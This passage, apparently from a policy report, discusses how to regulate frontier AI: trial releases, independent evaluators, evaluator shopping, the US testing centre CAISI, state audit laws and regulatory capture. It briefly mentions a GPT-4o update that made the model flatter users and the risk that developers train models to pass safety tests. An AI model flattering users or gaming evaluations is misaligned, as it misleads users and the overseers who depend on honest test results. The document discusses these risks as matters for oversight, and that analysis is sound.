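Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they would bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each industry could correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the risks. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler policy also helps. The government bans the technology in the most dangerous industries until a disaster looks unlikely, and lets other industries use it freely. This is closer to the EU's stricter rules for high-risk uses than to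 requiring approval for each model.

The 40 years should not be taken as advice, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions. They assumed that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the economist Joshua Gans assumed instead that people learn through use, and found that this can justify faster adoption if the adoption is reversible. OpenAI, for example, learned through use that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users, and could withdraw it.

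Guerreiro and colleagues focused on a different problem: developers may honestly believe their models are safer than the rest of society thinks. Suppose a release would earn a developer $1 billion, and society expects it to cause $2 billion of harm. If the developer expects only $0.2 billion of harm, a law that makes it pay for all the actual damage won't stop the release. Charging it in advance doesn't solve the problem either, because the right charge depends on what the developer believes, and it could pay less by pretending to be more worried than it is.

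In one theoretical model, a regulator could do better with a two-stage policy. If the risk is low enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it permits a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve the AI or have it withdrawn. In the theoretical model, this policy gives the best possible outcome for society, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. It also works when the developer couldn't pay for all the harm. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar trials since Britain's did in 2015.

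If a model's release can't be reversed, a trial release has no value, because the regulator can't act on what it learns. The regulator then has to decide once, before release, and should allow only models whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm.

This is a strong theoretical case for approval, but the paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and it measures society's welfare by the regulator's own beliefs. A regulator that was far too cautious would therefore appear to be making perfect decisions. An earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), found instead that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough on its own, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap. The answer evidently depends a great deal on which problems the economists include in the model.

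The 2026 version also assumes that harm to the public grows in proportion to the number of users, so a trial with 1 per cent of the population does 1 per cent of the harm. That is reasonable for a model that spreads false information but wrong for one that could help make a virus, because a single user might cause the whole catastrophe. A trial limited to trusted organisations, like Project Glasswing, largely avoids this danger, but it reveals little about what criminals would do with the model.

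## Who would examine the models?

The usefulness of a trial release or a safety case depends on who judges the results. Most people who could judge frontier models work for the companies that build them. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

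A government could hire its own examiners, license private ones or rely on a body that the industry pays for.

| | Government agency | Licensed private evaluators | Industry-funded body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Knows weapons and intelligence; struggles to match industry pay | Can pay more, but experts are scarce | Can borrow the developers' own engineers |
| Speed | Depends on its budget | Can hire as demand grows | Probably fast, since its members want to release models |
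| Secrecy | Can use classified information, but may also hide its findings | Needs security clearances; can publish more freely | Members may fear that rivals will learn their secrets |
| Independence | Exposed to politicians | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Weak unless outsiders control the board |
| Legal power | Can block a model if the law allows it | Can refuse a certificate, which matters only if the law requires one | Covers only members, unless the law makes them join, as it does for most stockbrokers |

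OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law relies on both a government testing centre and private auditors. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the United States has only about five frontier developers, so government examiners could be faster and more independent than a new private profession. A private evaluator that offends one developer may lose a fifth of its market, which makes it harder to stay independent. But Khan warns that agencies have no workable system yet for sharing the government's secret knowledge of weapons with model testers, so that knowledge can't help them until one exists.

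### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed a way to use private expertise without letting developers set their own safety goals. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark later co-founded Anthropic.

Under their plan, the government first sets a required result, such as a maximum number of deaths per billion miles for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, and each carmaker hires one. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, checks whether its customers follow them and penalises those that don't. If it fails to achieve the required result, it can lose its licence.

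Private regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on safety, because the government sets the same goal for all of them. One might win customers by monitoring cars automatically instead of sending inspectors. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) applies the idea to frontier developers and hopes that competing private bodies will discover new ways to use AI in regulation.

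The plan depends on the government being able to measure the result. It can count car crashes, but AI catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a careful private regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent a year, while a careless one lets it rise to 2 per cent. The chance of going five years without a catastrophe is 99.5 per cent under the careful regulator and still 90 per cent under the careless one. The government would probably renew both licences, and developers would have good reason to choose the cheaper regulator. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, accept that the model won't work in all circumstances, and catastrophic risk looks like one of the exceptions.

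### When developers choose their evaluator

Anthropic's framework uses the term "evaluator shopping" for a company's search for the evaluator who will ask the least and judge most generously. This can work even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous, but the evidence is hard to read, so each evaluator has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly calling it safe. If the company asks one evaluator, it has a 20 per cent chance of a favourable report. If it can ask five in private and publish the best report, the chance is:

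1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

The framework suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. Random assignment would bring the chance in the example back to 20 per cent, as long as the company couldn't reject its evaluator. Ratings are less reliable, because a well-argued report can still be wrong.

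Developers could also pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator's income depended on pleasing one company. Evaluators would have to certify their independence, which might include disclosing their funding, shareholdings and board seats. They might also have to wait before taking a job with a developer.

Evaluators currently depend heavily on AI companies. According to Hatheway, METR tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and receives computing credits from developers it works with. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that developers can limit an outside firm's access or stop using the firm. Hatheway wants independent institutes with their own computing power and stable funding from governments and charities.

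Good evidence for random assignment and pooled funding comes from pollution auditing. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested both in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. The repeated measurements may have been essential, and a judgment about catastrophic risk is much harder to check than a measurement of smoke.

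### The American testing centre

The US government's main office for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has always depended on developers' consent. In August 2024 it announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it later renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Within a week the department had removed the announcement of the new agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

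CAISI also lost two directors in three months. The White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that the head of CAISI's parent institute would take over as acting director.

Accounts of what the staff did in the meantime conflict. Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional essay cites reports of a stop-work order so strict that employees couldn't talk to other agencies. But *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while testing continued internally. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports that testing continued, and says CAISI appears to have examined Anthropic's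 new model days before the government forced the company to suspend it. The results seem to have had little influence on that decision. CAISI most likely kept much of its technical work but lost its ability to publish assessments and its say in major decisions.

By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress its findings. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and money.

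The centre needs more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, so if five developers each released four covered models a year, it could spend at most $500,000 on each model, and that would leave nothing for research. A drug company pays the FDA more than $4 million to review one application with clinical data.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which decides which models the June executive order covers, has far greater resources. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part in the voluntary tests (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA knows a lot about hacking, but as a spy agency, it is unlikely to publish much of what it finds.

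### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget according to the Associated Press, or almost six times according to Transformer, which also reports that the institute has more than three times the staff. Like CAISI, it can't block a model, but it works closely with other agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This may mean that the British institute finds more, but the companies write those documents, and CAISI may have reported other flaws in secret.

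The British institute also has close ties to politicians. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. The comparison suggests that an evaluator with such ties can still do useful work if it has money and staff and the government lets it share its findings.

More staff won't solve every problem, because the testing methods are still immature. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. An older test might check only whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

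### Auditors in state law

California's SB 53 is meant to give lawmakers evidence before they decide on stricter rules. It lets developers design their own safety practices and disclose the results, while government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, supports this approach but concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks must be. If a company promises only "appropriate tests", an auditor can hardly show that it broke its promise.

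SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, but other state measures address this gap:

- **Illinois's SB 315** requires outside audits of large frontier developers.
- **California's SB 813**, as its sponsor introduced it in 2025, resembled a regulatory market. The attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries.
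- **California's AB 1405** concerns the auditors themselves. They would have to enrol with a state agency, and the public could report misconduct by them.

The defence in SB 813 would give developers a reason to seek certification, but it could also make them less careful once certified. Rogers found that injuries from some medical devices fell after their makers lost a similar defence. Anthropic's framework says that complying with a federal regime should not give a company immunity.

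OpenAI wants Congress to base a national law on SB 53, SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, with a yearly audit of whether developers follow the rules and their own frameworks. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. Khan objects that the audit wouldn't check whether a developer's public report was complete or whether the developer had good reason to black out parts of it.

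### Capture by the industry

Capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the companies it is supposed to control, and it can happen without bribery. For example, the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

AI regulators will be especially vulnerable to industry influence because they need the developers' knowledge. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it was testing. Hatheway notes that CAISI already describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

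People also move between the companies and the institutions that watch them. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit their work, but they show how small the pool of experts is. A ban on hiring from developers would shrink it further, and would have excluded Burns, whom Transformer calls "highly respected".

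### Political use of a power to block

The opposite danger is that politicians use safety rules to punish a company they dislike or to help its competitors. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Rasser recalls that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex". Three months after the Pentagon applied the label, the government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Michael has since joined the president's Super Intelligence Force, according to the Associated Press.

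None of this proves that the suspension was retaliation. Officials also restricted GPT-5.6, from Anthropic's main competitor, though by request rather than by order. The complaint about Fable came from Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and had little to gain from hurting it. Still, outsiders can't rule out a political motive, because the government hasn't published its evidence.

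Rasser also sees the suspension as capture, because the government acted on one company's claims about another company's product. Without a proper agency, companies can lobby whichever official will listen. Critics who fear that an agency would be captured or politicised therefore have to compare it with this informal system.

### Safeguards

| Safeguard | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
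| Published criteria | Companies can prepare, and outsiders can spot favours | The criteria become outdated, or developers train models to pass the tests |
| Deadlines | Officials can't delay a model indefinitely | The agency lacks the staff to finish in time |
| Written findings and court review | A judge can check the decision against the evidence | Judges often defer to the government on national security |
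| Equal treatment | Officials must hold equally capable models to the same standard | Two models are rarely exactly alike |
| Fixed terms and protected funding | Examiners can displease companies and politicians | A president may try to dismiss them anyway |

In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to limit access to models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their warning that an "ad hoc and unpredictable" approach could push customers towards Chinese models. In September, the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for documents on the government's testing framework. The administration then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

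A review deadline protects companies, but it can also weaken safety. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan concludes that the rule would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. A government hostile to regulation could defeat the review by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the law. If a missed deadline blocked the release, the same cut could keep models off the market. Protected funding therefore matters under either rule.

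Rasser proposes protected funding and fixed terms for the leaders of a new agency. Fixed terms may protect them less than they seem to, since President Trump dismissed members of independent commissions in 2025 before their terms ended. Rasser also wants remedies to be proportionate to the danger. For example, the agency could respond to a narrow jailbreak by requiring a repair and monitoring, so officials wouldn't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting the model down.

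Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and would give developers a fast way to challenge its decisions in court. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act at once, but its order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under such rules, the Commerce Department would have had to explain in June why it suspended Fable 5 when, according to Anthropic's own tests, much weaker models could write the same exploit.
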